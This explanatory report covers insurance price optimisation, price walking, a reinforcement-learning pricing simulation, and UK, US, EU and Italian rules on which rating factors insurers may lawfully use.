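A higher price earns more from each sale but makes a sale less likely. The best balance depends on the customer's *price elasticity*, *e*, the percentage by which the chance of a sale falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. If *e* is the same at every price, then *π*(*P*) = *kP*^(–*e*), where *k* is a constant. Setting the derivative of expected profit to zero gives *P* = *e*(*P* – *C*), and so:

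*P* = *C* × *e* / (*e* – 1)

This works only if *e* is greater than 1. Otherwise, raising the price always increases expected profit.

Take two customers who each have an expected cost of 400, with expenses left out for simplicity. The first has an elasticity of 5 and the second an elasticity of 3. The insurer's best prices are 400 × 5/4 = 500 and 400 × 3/2 = 600. If each customer has a 10 per cent chance of buying at 500, the expected profits are:

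| Price | First customer (*e* = 5): chance of sale | Expected profit | Second customer (*e* = 3): chance of sale | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 16.9% | 8.47 | 13.7% | 6.86 |
| 500 | 10.0% | **10.00** | 10.0% | 10.00 |
| 600 | 4.0% | 8.04 | 5.8% | **11.57** |
| 700 | 1.9% | 5.58 | 3.6% | 10.93 |

The constant *k* drops out of the formula, so the best price depends on how fast the chance of a sale falls as the price rises, not on how high that chance was to begin with. The loading also grows with cost. Adding 60 in expenses to each policy would raise the best prices to 575 and 690, an increase of more than 60 for both customers.

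Insurers rarely maximise profit on each customer separately, because they usually also want to keep a certain number of customers. The best price for one customer therefore depends on the prices offered to others. The renewal prices in the Dutch study were chosen to maximise total expected profit while keeping departures below a limit. With the matching method above, the best prices raised expected profit by up to 19.6 per cent without more customers leaving. A version that allowed any price change within the observed range and used boosted trees for the demand model gave an estimated gain of 102 per cent, with far fewer departures.

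Both figures are predictions, and no insurer tried the prices. The larger one is less reliable because that version removed much less of the difference in risk between customers who got different price changes. Some of what it treated as price sensitivity may be the effect of confounding.

In Tamraz and Yang's simulation, the insurer instead maximises premium income while winning between 45 and 50 per cent of 1,000 customers. It may change each price by up to 20 per cent. Before optimisation, the insurer was the most expensive of ten for 4 per cent of the customers and the cheapest for none. Afterwards, it was the most expensive for 39 per cent and the cheapest for 29 per cent. Expected premium income rose by 6.4 per cent, but by 7.5 per cent when the insurer was limited to a narrower range of price changes, which should be impossible if the algorithm had found the best prices in both cases.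 Tamraz and Yang also assume that the insurer knows every rival's price and that no rival reacts.

### Renewal prices that rise with tenure

An insurer has more room to raise prices at renewal, because many customers accept the new price without comparing it with others. British regulators call it *price walking* when an insurer keeps raising a customer's price as their tenure (the number of years they have been with the insurer) grows.

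Suppose a policy costs the insurer 400 every year, and it charges 360 in the first year, then 430, 480 and 520. If 80 per cent of customers stay at each renewal, the expected profit per new customer over four years is:

–40 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.64 × 80 + 0.512 × 120 = 96.64

The insurer loses 40 on anyone who leaves after a year. Someone who switches every year and always gets a first-year price of 360 pays 1,440 over the four years, while someone who stays pays 1,790 for the same cover and risk. A demand model makes the strategy more profitable because the insurer can use it to give the largest increases to the customers it considers least likely to leave.

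Pricing several years together can also limit early price increases, because a high price in the first year makes the policy less competitive in later ones. In the Dutch study, early increases were slightly smaller when three renewals in a row were optimised together.

### Pricing on comparison websites

An insurer must send its price to a comparison website without knowing what its rivals will quote. In Britain, insurers receive only summary figures for rivals' prices, often weeks after the quote, and a rival may have changed its prices several times in a week. Treetanthiploet and colleagues, some of whom worked for the British insurer esure, tested whether *reinforcement learning* could be used to set prices under these conditions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward.

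They treated each customer as a separate decision with no effect on the next, a set-up known as a contextual bandit. Letting an untrained program quote real prices would be expensive, so they trained it in a simulator:

1. Fit a demand model to past quotes, including the rival prices that became known later. Require that the chance of a sale never rise with the price.
2. Draw a customer from the records. The program sees the customer's characteristics, but not the rival prices, and multiplies a benchmark premium by a number between 0.7 and 1.3.
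3. Calculate the reward: the predicted chance of a sale times the price minus the expected cost.
4. Update the program. One part, the *critic*, learns to predict the reward for each customer and price. The other, the *actor*, shifts towards prices for which the critic predicts a high reward.

The main innovation is the reward in step 3, which uses the expected profit and so gives the program a useful signal for almost every quote. A standard program would get a reward only when a simulated customer bought, so nearly all of its attempts would get no reward and it would learn slowly.

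The data were synthetic but modelled on esure's: 35,000 customers with 16 characteristics each, of whom 7,000 served as the test set. A customer's chance of buying depended only on a relative price:

*z* = (*P* – *A*) / (*B* – *A*)

Here *A* is the average of the five cheapest quotes and *B* the average of the next five. The chance of a sale is zero when *P* is at or above *A*, and rises towards 20 per cent as *P* falls far below it. Suppose *A* is 500, *B* is 550 and the customer's expected cost is 400. The most profitable price is then about 452, with a 4.5 per cent chance of a sale. If rivals charged more, so that the two averages were 600 and 660, the best price would rise to about 506, even though the customer's expected cost would still be 400.

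The new program earned more than a standard reinforcement-learning program, a program that set prices at random, and three programs that estimated rival prices with large errors. Only a program that knew the true demand curve and every rival price earned more. The random program quickly lost money, which supports the decision to train in a simulator.

The test was fairly easy because the same demand curve generated the training data and determined the results, and rivals did not respond. The three programs that estimated rival prices were typically off by 30 per cent, a large error when a small change in relative price decides the sale. Because every simulated customer reacted to relative price in the same way, the experiment cannot show how well such a program would detect differences in price sensitivity between customers.

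### The UK ban on charging renewing customers more

The British rules began with a "super-complaint" that the charity Citizens Advice made to the competition authority about what it called the loyalty penalty. Oxera's *Which direction is the FCA walking on prices?* explains that this was part of the reason the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its study of home and motor insurance. Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices* reported the interim findings that about six million customers lost out because they did not shop around. They would have saved around £1.2 billion a year, or £200 each, by paying the average premium for their risk.

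The final study, in September 2020, concluded that most firms used complex techniques to identify customers who were unlikely to switch, and took this into account in their prices. Many customers did not know about the practice. Some firms also made leaving difficult, for example by requiring customers to phone to cancel automatic renewal.

Since 1 January 2022, a firm's renewal price for home or motor insurance and related extras must be no greater than the *equivalent new business price*, the price it would offer the same customer as a new one. The proposal, as quoted by Insurance Times, specified a new customer using the same sales channel. The rule prevents firms from basing prices on tenure, but it does not require equal loadings. The two customers with elasticities of 5 and 3 could still get renewal offers of 500 and 600, as long as the insurer would quote those prices to equivalent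 new customers. A separate rule requires products to offer fair value.

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, measured what happened next. They work for the FCA, so the regulator was evaluating its own policy. They collected about a tenth of the customer records of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, covering the start of 2019 to March 2024.

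| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022–March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Home, how much more existing customers paid | £95.38 | £49.17 |
| Motor, how much more new customers paid | £20.76 | £109.19 |

The gap between new and existing customers' home insurance prices almost halved because new customers paid more, while existing customers' prices stayed the same. Costs were rising quickly, so existing customers still gained. In motor insurance, the average price rose by £111.14 for new customers and £22.71 for existing ones. This larger gap is intended, because renewing drivers are considerably less risky on average and had been paying almost as much as new ones.

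These averages do not control for differences in risk, so the remaining £49.17 in home insurance does not prove that price walking continues. When supervisors questioned firms whose margins still rose with customer tenure, they mostly found technical errors or acceptable explanations.

To separate the effect of the ban from inflation, Chan and colleagues grouped policies by insurer, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group, they estimated how much the margin rose with each year of tenure before the ban. They then compared price changes in groups that had walked prices steeply with changes in groups that had done so less or not at all. They estimated that the ban saved motor insurance customers an average of £6.63 per policy, or about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted savings of £2.5 billion in motor insurance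 and £1.7 billion in home insurance, but the evaluation found no statistically significant effect in home insurance.

The ban applied to every firm, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. If the ban raised or lowered prices across the whole market by the same amount, this method would not detect the change.

The evidence on the quality of cover is mixed. Cover limits rose, but so did the compulsory excess, or deductible, in motor insurance. Chan and colleagues found no sign that insurers had removed features from their main products. The consumer organisation Fairer Finance objected that the FCA was playing down the growth of policies with less cover, since research cited in the evaluation showed that the number of "essentials" policies had tripled.

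### State rules in the United States

American regulators mostly rely on older laws against unfairly discriminatory rates, and have issued bulletins saying that price optimisation breaks these laws. The bulletins differ in wording, and some go further than the British rule.

Maryland was the first state to ban price optimization, in 2014. According to Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026), the state's bulletin cites a 1997 court decision and covers essentially any variation in rates based on factors other than the risk of loss. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Price-Optimization* gives consumers a narrower description, that two people with similar risks should not pay different rates just because one is more likely to shop around.

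Several states followed:

- **Vermont**, June 2015. Insurers may not adjust personal insurance rates for reasons unrelated to risk, Insurance Journal (2015) reported. They must also disclose in their rate filings whether they use such factors, including price elasticity.
- **Colorado**, late 2015. A draft by the Colorado Division of Insurance (2015) described the target as measuring individual customers' willingness to pay more than others with similar risk. The final bulletin gave insurers that used price optimisation 90 days to file new rates, as Insurance Journal (2015) reported.
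- **Minnesota**, November 2015. The commissioner ordered insurers to stop using it in car and home insurance, on the grounds that it charges people with similar risk profiles different premiums, according to Insurance Journal's *Minnesota Bars Use of Price Optimization in Insurance Rates* (2015).
- **Virginia**, April 2016. A letter to insurers stated that the state had not permitted techniques that raise premiums for people unlikely to look for a better deal, Insurance Journal (2016) reported.

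In September 2026, after the governor told it to address rising costs, the Texas Department of Insurance issued a bulletin restating existing law. The average home premium in Texas had risen by 79 per cent since 2020, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Directs the Texas Department of Insurance* (2026). Sugrim's *Texas price optimization is unfairly discriminatory* (2026) reports that the bulletin acknowledges price optimisation has no universally accepted definition, but treats it as unfairly discriminatory for two customers with the same risk profile to pay different premiums. Insurers that break the rule may face enforcement action. The department's *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing* (2026) gives the example of charging long-standing customers more because the company assumes they are less likely to shop around.

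The ban applies to all insurance products the department regulates, according to the governor's announcement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Governor Abbott Reminds Insurers of Price Optimization Ban Under Texas Law* (2026). Read literally, the Texas wording would even forbid charging more to a customer who costs more to serve. The table compares the British and Texas rules for customers with the same risk.

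| Price difference | UK renewal rule | Texas bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| New customers pay 500 and 600 because one is less sensitive to price | Not covered | Forbidden |
| A renewing customer pays 480 and an equivalent new one pays 430 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One customer pays 40 more because a broker takes 40 more in commission | Not covered | Forbidden if read literally |

In October 2026, the West Virginia Offices of the Insurance Commissioner warned in a bulletin, "Unfair Discrimination in Rating", that some insurers selling personal policies in the state may be using price optimisation. The bulletin describes this as varying rates based on factors other than risk, including predictions from the elasticity of demand. Rabb (2026), in *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?*, found that the commissioner would not explain what had prompted the warning, which came more than ten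 years after 11 other states had acted. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, told Rabb that no US property and casualty insurer uses the practice, and State Farm denied using it, but neither the commissioner nor the industry published evidence.

### What insurers and consumer groups argue

One defence of price optimisation is that insurers have to recover the cost of advertising and commission from the customers who stay. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* cites estimates that attracting a new customer can cost up to twelve or twenty times as much as keeping one, so an insurer can save money by offering a discount to someone who is about to leave. But if existing customers cost so much less to keep, a price based on each year's costs would fall at renewal. Recovering the initial expense can justify higher prices for a while, but not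 increases that continue long after the insurer has recovered it.

Insurers can also point out that customers who shop around benefit. The FCA recognised before the ban that regular switchers might end up worse off, and new customers' prices did rise afterwards, although inflation accounts for an unknown part of the increase. Intelligent Insurer (2020) reported that the broker Willis and the credit-rating agency Moody's had warned of weaker competition, lower profits and worse results for consumers. The evaluation does not support the claim that the ban raised prices generally, at least in motor insurance. Ongoing compliance costs were higher than predicted, averaging £1.2 million for large firms against a forecast of £0.7 million. Large firms' one-off costs were lower than predicted, at £6.3 million against £9.4 million. Only some firms supplied cost figures, and those with high costs may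 have been more likely to reply.

Some price differences that look like price optimisation also have a basis in cost. Chan and colleagues note that customers who phone cost more to serve than those who go online, and that older people are more likely to phone. An insurer that earned the same profit from everyone would therefore charge older people slightly more relative to their expected claims.

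The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization* argues that price optimization raises premiums for loyal customers and for people who lack the time, choices or means to shop around, whatever their risk. A demand model cannot distinguish customers who accept a high price because they are content with the insurer from those who accept it because they find it hard to compare offers. The British findings support this concern, since customers who paid high premiums were less likely to understand insurance products or how renewing affected their price. The FCA's *Premium hikes driven by claims costs* also describes the loyal customers who paid more as often vulnerable.

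Price walking also wastes the time customers spend switching to avoid the next increase and the money insurers spend replacing them. The FCA expected its ban to reduce this switching, saving firms between £513 million and £594 million over ten years and saving customers time worth another £299 million to £345 million. After the ban, long-standing customers left less often, but newer customers left more often. The evaluation did not put a value on the time saved.

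## Deciding which price differences are lawful

American regulators object to price optimisation because customers who cost the same to insure pay different prices. Price differences are harder to judge when customers cost different amounts. An insurer with good evidence that one group claims more than another may still have to charge both the same, because the law forbids it to use the factor that distinguishes them.

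A reviewer who wants to know whether a price difference is lawful can ask these questions in order:

1. Which jurisdiction's law applies, and to which line of insurance?
2. Does that law ban the factor outright?
3. Is the factor a *protected characteristic*, meaning an attribute such as sex or race whose use in pricing the law forbids or limits?
4. Do cost data support the difference?
5. If the factor looks neutral, does it burden a protected group, and can the insurer justify that?

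Suppose an insurer charges a 22-year-old man 100 more than a woman of the same age with the same car, and its records show that such men cost 100 more to insure. In a US state that lets insurers use sex, the difference is lawful because the cost data support it. In Germany or Britain, it is illegal whatever the data show. If the man instead pays 100 more because his car has a bigger engine, the difference is generally lawful in all three places, provided that bigger engines lead to higher claims. But men drive more powerful cars on average, so pricing by engine size still tends to raise men's premiums more than women's.

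### The American rule and the exceptions to it

Each US state regulates its own insurance market, but most require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. For a policy with expected claims of 400 and expenses of 60, a price of 900 would probably be excessive, while 350 would be inadequate because an insurer that charged it widely could run out of money to pay claims.

The ban on unfair discrimination mostly concerns cost, so by itself it lets an insurer use almost any factor that predicts claims. States therefore also ban particular factors, and these bans vary by state. Only a few states, including Massachusetts and Hawaii, bar insurers from using marital status in motor insurance, according to a *Los Angeles Times* article reposted by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. A national insurer may need a different set of rating factors for each state.

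### California's list of permitted factors

In most places an insurer can use any factor that the law does not forbid, but a motor insurer in California can use only factors that the state has approved. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, "the use of any criterion without approval shall constitute unfair discrimination".

Proposition 103 also ranks the factors. A driver's safety record must matter most, then annual mileage, then years of driving experience. Optional factors come last, and the state's insurance commissioner must have approved them as having "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss". If an optional factor predicts claims better than mileage in an insurer's data, the insurer has to adjust the relativities from its model until the factors have the required order of influence.

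The commissioner's regulations of 1996 list the optional factors, which include the type of vehicle and the driver's academic standing. They also forbid any factor based on race, language, religion, national origin, age or sexual orientation, among other attributes. The ban on age has less effect than it may seem, because insurers must use years of driving experience, which a driver's age limits.

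California removed sex from the permitted factors on 1 January 2019. Marital status is still on the list, and in 2022 Adamma Ison and other unmarried drivers asked a court to order its removal. They said its use raised unmarried drivers' premiums by about $56 to $100. They did not dispute that marital status predicts claims. They argued that Proposition 103 requires insurers to obey civil rights laws, and that in 2005 the legislature had added marital status to the characteristics protected by the Unruh Civil Rights Act, the state's main law against discrimination by businesses.

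In *Ison v. Lara* (2026), the California Court of Appeal ruled against the drivers by two votes to one. The majority relied on a clause under which the Unruh Act gives nobody a right that is "conditioned or limited by law". It counted the 1996 regulation as such a law, so the specific permission for insurers overrode the general ban on discrimination. Justice Tucher, dissenting, pointed out that the whole court agreed insurers must obey later amendments to the Unruh Act, and argued that the permission therefore ended when marital status became protected.

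The judges also disagreed about a 2008 amendment to a separate motor insurance law. Read literally, the amendment forbids higher prices based on any characteristic listed in the Unruh Act. The majority rejected that reading because the legislator who wrote the bill had said in a letter printed in the Assembly's journal that it was not meant to change the commissioner's list. The court did not decide whether someone could sue an insurer directly for using a factor that a regulation allows.

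Two months later, on 16 September 2026, Commissioner Ricardo Lara proposed ending the use of marital status anyway, according to the California Department of Insurance (2026). InsuranceNewsNet's *Could marital status be the next insurance rating factor to fall?* (2026) reports that supporters want prices to depend mainly on driving behaviour, while insurers defend marital status as a measure of risk. The deciding question in the case was who has the power to remove a factor from the list, and the commissioner clearly does.

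### Colorado's test for outside data

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, goes further than the basic American rule by also covering neutral factors. It applies to insurers' use of "external consumer data", such as credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership, education and occupation, and of algorithms that use such data. The protected characteristics are race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression.

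The insurer breaks the law if all of these are true:

- The data or algorithm is correlated with a protected characteristic.
- Its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic.
- The negative outcome exceeds the data's reasonable correlation with the insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs.

Suppose a credit-based score raises the average price for one ethnic group by 60, and the group's higher claims account for 40 of that. The insurer would struggle to defend the other 20. If claims accounted for the full 60, the insurer would have a good defence even though the group paid more. However, the law does not define "reasonable correlation" with a number, and it leaves much to the regulator's rules on how insurers must test their models. The regulator has written these rules one line of insurance at a time, starting with life insurance.

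### The Test-Achats judgment and engine size

The European Union's ban on pricing by sex began in 2004 with Directive 2004/113/EC, which required equal treatment of men and women in the sale of goods and services. Article 5(1) prohibited insurers from charging individuals different premiums or paying them different benefits because of their sex. But Article 5(2) let member states keep such differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Many states did, including Britain, Germany, France and Italy.

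Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception. On 1 March 2011 the European Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned that the directive was meant to achieve equal treatment and that an exception with no end date could let states put that off indefinitely, which conflicted with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It did not find that the insurers' statistics were wrong. Clifford Chance's *Client briefing on Test-Achats case judgment* (2011) called the result a fundamental change to how insurers in some countries calculate premiums.

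The ban applies to the price an individual pays. HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019), a review of the British version of the rule, explains that insurers can still use sex when they decide how much money to set aside for future claims, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) and plan their advertising.

The European Commission's guidance also lets insurers use factors correlated with sex, as long as they are "true risk factors in their own right". Its example is engine size, which insurers may use even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. An occupation such as nursing is harder to judge. In a presentation to Irish actuaries, Grennan (2012) asked whether nursing justifies a lower premium or is a proxy for sex.

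Comparing costs within each sex can show whether a factor affects risk or only stands in for sex. Suppose women cost 300 to insure and men 400, whatever their job, and that 90 per cent of nurses but half of other drivers are women. Nurses then cost 310 on average and everyone else 350. A model without data on sex would give nurses a discount of about 11 per cent, although nursing has no effect on risk. Comparing female nurses with other women, and male nurses with other men, would reveal this, because nurses would cost the same as other drivers of their sex. Engine size would pass the same check if drivers of cars with larger engines cost more among both women and men. The guidance does not prescribe this or any other statistical method.

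ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule* reports the credit-rating agency Fitch's case for using occupation in pricing. In a 2011 survey by the comparison website Confused.com, harbour pilots, who are mostly men, got lower quotes than nurses, and owners of mobile discos got the highest. Disco owners drive late at night, when fatal accidents are most frequent. Insurers could still price by sex in 2011 and did not need occupation as a stand-in for it, so these figures suggest that occupation matters separately. But harbour pilots are probably older than nurses on average, which could account for some of the difference.

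### The AI Act covers life and health insurance

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies that develop or use AI systems for purposes it classes as high-risk, but it does not list lawful rating factors. The high-risk uses in Annex III include risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, as the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026) notes. Annex III does not list motor or home insurance.

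Companies with high-risk systems will have to write technical documentation, manage risks and register the systems in an EU database, among other duties. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 16 June the European Parliament (2026) voted to postpone them so that the necessary technical standards could be ready. The change is now in force, and the requirements will apply to insurance pricing from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

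The delay does not affect older law. A health insurer that charges women more than men breaks the 2004 directive today, whether it uses a neural network or a printed table.

### Birthplace in Italian motor insurance

Italian insurers freely used nationality in their prices until 2010. That year a Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 sued an insurer after getting a quote with a 30 per cent surcharge for citizenship. *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris, Mishler and colleagues, 2021) describes how the lawsuit grew to include other companies and drew the attention of UNAR, the national office against racial discrimination. The insurance supervisor, IVASS, found that a quarter of the companies it sampled used nationality as a risk factor.

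One insurer told UNAR that it used birthplace as a proxy for the country where a driver got their licence, because learning under different traffic rules affects risk. The insurer could have asked drivers where they got their licence, which may indeed affect risk. Someone who left Tunisia at the age of three and learned to drive in Rome would have paid the surcharge even though the insurer's reason didn't apply to them. UNAR recommended that companies charge Italians and foreigners the same when everything else is equal. Two of the insurers then promised to remove citizenship from their models, which settled the lawsuit.

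In 2014 IVASS, Italy's insurance supervisor, asked all insurers in the country not to use country of birth when calculating quotes. The request was guidance, not a binding ban, so a reviewer has to treat it as strong evidence of how the supervisor reads discrimination law. AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* describes what seems to be a separate case, which Udo Enwereuzor, an Italian-Nigerian policy adviser, brought against the insurer Linear in 2012. Linear stopped using nationality in its pricing after a Bologna court issued a decree in 2018.

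Fabris and colleagues express the rule behind both the EU ban and the Italian guidance as an equation. Let *s* be the sensitive attribute, *x* everything else about the customer and *f* the pricing formula. The insurer complies if

*f*(*s*, *x*) = *f*(*s*′, *x*)

for every *x* and every pair of values *s* and *s*′. Changing only the customer's birthplace must leave the price the same. The condition places no limit on how the insurer uses *x*, even if *x* contains a close substitute for birthplace.

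Mps, an insurer whose quotes still varied with birthplace when AlgorithmWatch tested them, defended itself with cost data. It had found that people who live away from their place of birth drive less, and on quieter roads. This finding could justify a discount for someone born in Naples who lives in Rome, but not a higher price for people born abroad, who also live away from their birthplace.

### Exceptions in the British Equality Act

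Britain amended the Equality Act 2010 to apply the Test-Achats judgment, and kept the ban on pricing insurance by sex after leaving the EU. The Act treats other characteristics differently, mostly through exceptions in Schedule 3.

An insurer may charge a disabled customer more if the decision is reasonable and based on information that is relevant to the risk and comes from a source on which it is reasonable to rely. Financial companies have a broader exception for age, but an insurer that considers age when assessing risk must still use relevant information from a reasonable source. Race has no such exception, and the Act's definition of race includes nationality and national origins, so an insurer could not use claims data to defend a surcharge for foreign-born drivers. Insurers can use marital status because the Act protects marriage at work but not when someone buys a service.

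The Act also forbids *indirect discrimination*. This occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the company cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If a postcode relativity raised prices mainly for one ethnic group, the insurer could argue that matching price to risk is a legitimate aim. It would then need evidence that the postcode predicts claims, and it would have to answer anyone who suggested a less harmful factor that works as well.

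The table compares the rules for motor insurance.

| Factor | California | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Banned since 2019 | Banned since December 2012 | Banned since December 2012 |
| Age | Banned, but years of driving experience are compulsory | No EU-wide ban | Allowed with relevant, reliable information |
| Marital status | Allowed, with a ban proposed | No EU-wide ban | Allowed |
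| National origin or birthplace | Ban on national origin | Italian guidance against birthplace | National origin banned as part of race |
| Type of car or engine | Allowed | Allowed as a true risk factor | Allowed if justified |

### Why lawmakers ban some factors and keep others

Most people accept mileage as a rating factor because someone who drives more has more chances to crash. It is less obvious why marriage would affect claims. Actuaries reply that insurers should not have to prove a factor causes accidents, because claims records rarely can prove it and the requirement would remove many accepted factors. Being 19 does not itself cause crashes, for example, but insurers that ignored age would have to charge older drivers more to cover the difference. In 1990, a Los Angeles judge threw out regulations in which California's insurance commissioner had tried to remove postcodes, age,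 sex and marital status from motor pricing. The judge did so because prices had to follow cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurance Rules Would Hike Cost for Most Drivers*. The actuarial argument is weaker where nobody understands the correlation, as with credit scores, because an unexplained link may disappear without warning.

Another common reason for banning a price difference is that people should not pay more for something they cannot change. When California banned pricing by sex, Commissioner Dave Jones said the new rule would base rates on factors within a driver's control (California Department of Insurance, *Commissioner issues regulations prohibiting gender discrimination in automobile insurance rates*, 2019). Charging for controllable behaviour also gives drivers a reason to change it, which pricing by sex cannot do. But insurance covers many risks that nobody controls,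 such as hail, and the law does not apply the principle consistently. Italian insurers, for example, may price by age, and drivers aged 18 to 24 pay nearly double the national average. In a survey of consumers in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Switzerland, people generally accepted risk-based prices but objected most to pricing by age and sex.

Privacy is a reason to restrict factors such as driving data or medical history, even though they may predict claims very well. Actuaries reply that banning a simple factor can make insurers more intrusive. In its assessment of the sex ban, the British government predicted that insurers would have to ask customers new questions. HM Treasury later noted in a review that telematics had grown substantially since then. A driver who once had to tick "male" or "female" might now get the lowest price only by letting the insurer record every journey.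 It is unclear how much of the growth in telematics the ban caused, since the technology was also getting cheaper.

Lawmakers treat race and national origin more strictly than age largely because of past exclusion. Insurers and lenders once refused whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there, and using race today could preserve the effects of that exclusion, even if the claims data were accurate. Actuaries can answer that matching prices to claims in every neighbourhood best protects against exclusion, because an insurer that has to sell at a loss in some areas will try to avoid customers there. This argument assumes that prices do match claims. Fabris and colleagues mention a Missouri study by Harrington and Niehaus that found no sign of higher insurance profits in areas with more minority residents, but also later work with less reassuring conclusions.

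The case for restricting price differences is stronger when insurance is compulsory. Drivers must buy liability cover and often need a car to get to work, so they cannot respond to an unfair price by going without insurance. Italy also requires insurers to offer this cover to every driver. Compulsion makes bans safer in one way, because low-risk drivers who are overcharged cannot leave the market altogether. However, Schmeiser, Störmer and Wagner (2014) warn that a ban in a compulsory line may lead to excessive risk-taking and a higher average level of risk, because some people no longer pay for the risk they bring. Oxera's *Risk based pricing* (2018) argues for leaving insurers mostly free to set prices and helping people through incentives or safety nets. A subsidy for low-income drivers, for example, would keep the price difference between safe and dangerous cars, but taxpayers would have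 to fund the subsidy.

### Who pays when insurers must merge two groups

A ban often redistributes money within the protected group as well as between groups. Take 100 drivers, half of them women:

| | Women | Men | Expected cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk drivers | 40 | 20 | 400 |
| Higher-risk drivers | 10 | 30 | 600 |

If the insurer can separate lower-risk from higher-risk drivers, women pay 440 on average and men 520. Suppose a regulator objects that women make up two-thirds of the lower-priced class but only a quarter of the higher-priced class, and the insurer merges the two. Everyone then pays 480. Women pay 40 more on average and men 40 less, but the ten higher-risk women each pay 120 less, and the 20 lower-risk men each pay 80 more.

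In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) prove a general version of this trade-off. If every customer pays exactly their own risk price, there is a limit to how similar the classes can be in their mix of protected groups. Making them more similar always moves some prices away from risk. Instead of changing its classes, an insurer can transfer money between them through surcharges and rebates. Hansen and colleagues show how to find the transfers that achieve a chosen average effect for each group while keeping individual prices as close to risk as possible.

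### What happened to prices after the EU banned pricing by sex

Before the ban, the British government forecast that premiums for young women could rise by up to 25 per cent, while men's could fall by 10 per cent. An early study reported in Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22% after gender-based pricing* (2013) seemed to confirm the forecast rise for young women. A survey by the motoring organisation AA, reported by ITIJ, found a smaller rise, and figures from the comparison website GoCompare, cited by Newcastle University (2016), showed almost none.

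| Source of figure | Period | Young women | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government forecast | Before the ban | Up to 25% more | Men 10% less |
| Canadian Underwriter | First weeks of the ban | 22.1% or £231 more (ages 17–19) | Not given |
| AA survey | After the ban | About 12% more | Young men about the same |
| GoCompare | November 2012 to November 2013 | £9 more (ages 17–20) | All drivers £146 less on average |

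These results conflict less than they appear to, because the whole British market became cheaper during 2013, which hid much of the ban's effect. If young women paid £9 more while the average driver paid £146 less, young women lost about £155 relative to that average. The comparison is rough, because young drivers pay far more than average and their prices might have moved differently from the average even without a ban. Still, all of the figures suggest that young women did worse than other drivers. The forecast that young men would gain has less support.

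A ban may raise the average price as well as redistribute costs among customers. Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* (2018) found that in Belgium and the Netherlands, which had banned pricing by sex in motor insurance before the EU did, the unisex price was higher than the average of the separate prices for men and women would have been. Insurers may have added a margin because they did not know what mix of customers they would attract, or to cover the cost of changing their systems. Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization* cites a German newspaper's headline about the first weeks of the EU ban, "More expensive for all", but such early reports could not show whether the increases would last. HM Treasury's review found in 2019 that British premiums had since stabilised and that the ban had no significant ongoing costs for insurers, although the review relied mainly on interviews with the industry.

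### Whether insurers replaced sex with correlated factors

*How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) uses 2011 prices and about 36,000 liability policies from a German motor insurer to estimate the effect of no longer pricing by sex. Before the ban, men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 more than comparable women. The difference almost vanished in middle age, and women aged 71 to 75 paid about €37 more than comparable men. A ban would therefore tend to help young men and older women.

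They compared two ways of removing sex:

1. Drop it from the regression and estimate everything else again. The coefficients of correlated factors then change to absorb part of its effect.
2. Estimate the regression with sex included, so that each other factor gets only its own effect. Then charge everyone the average over men and women, weighted by their numbers. Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed this method in 2011.

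A simulation in the same study shows how the first method creates proxies. Claims depended on three variables, two of them correlated. When the researchers left out one of the correlated pair, the coefficient on the other rose from 4.04 to 5.24 because it now included part of the missing variable's effect.

On the German policies, the two methods gave nearly the same prices for middle-aged drivers. They differed for the young and the old, and most of all for young women. Men aged 21 to 25 had cars averaging 78 kilowatts of engine power, compared with 59 for women, so engine power became a proxy for sex when sex was dropped. An insurer could easily strengthen this effect by adding interactions between age and factors such as engine power or mileage. Dropping sex barely reduced the share of variation in log prices that the regression explained, from 83.9 to 83.6 per cent.

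Aseervatham and colleagues expected insurers to choose the first method because it is simpler and predicts claims better. The second also requires the insurer to know each customer's sex, which may look odd when the law bans using it. But they based their predictions on one company's prices before the ban, so the results do not show what insurers did afterwards. The study also shows how much prices can reveal, since a year of claims was too little to recover the insurer's pricing model, but the premiums followed the rating factors closely.

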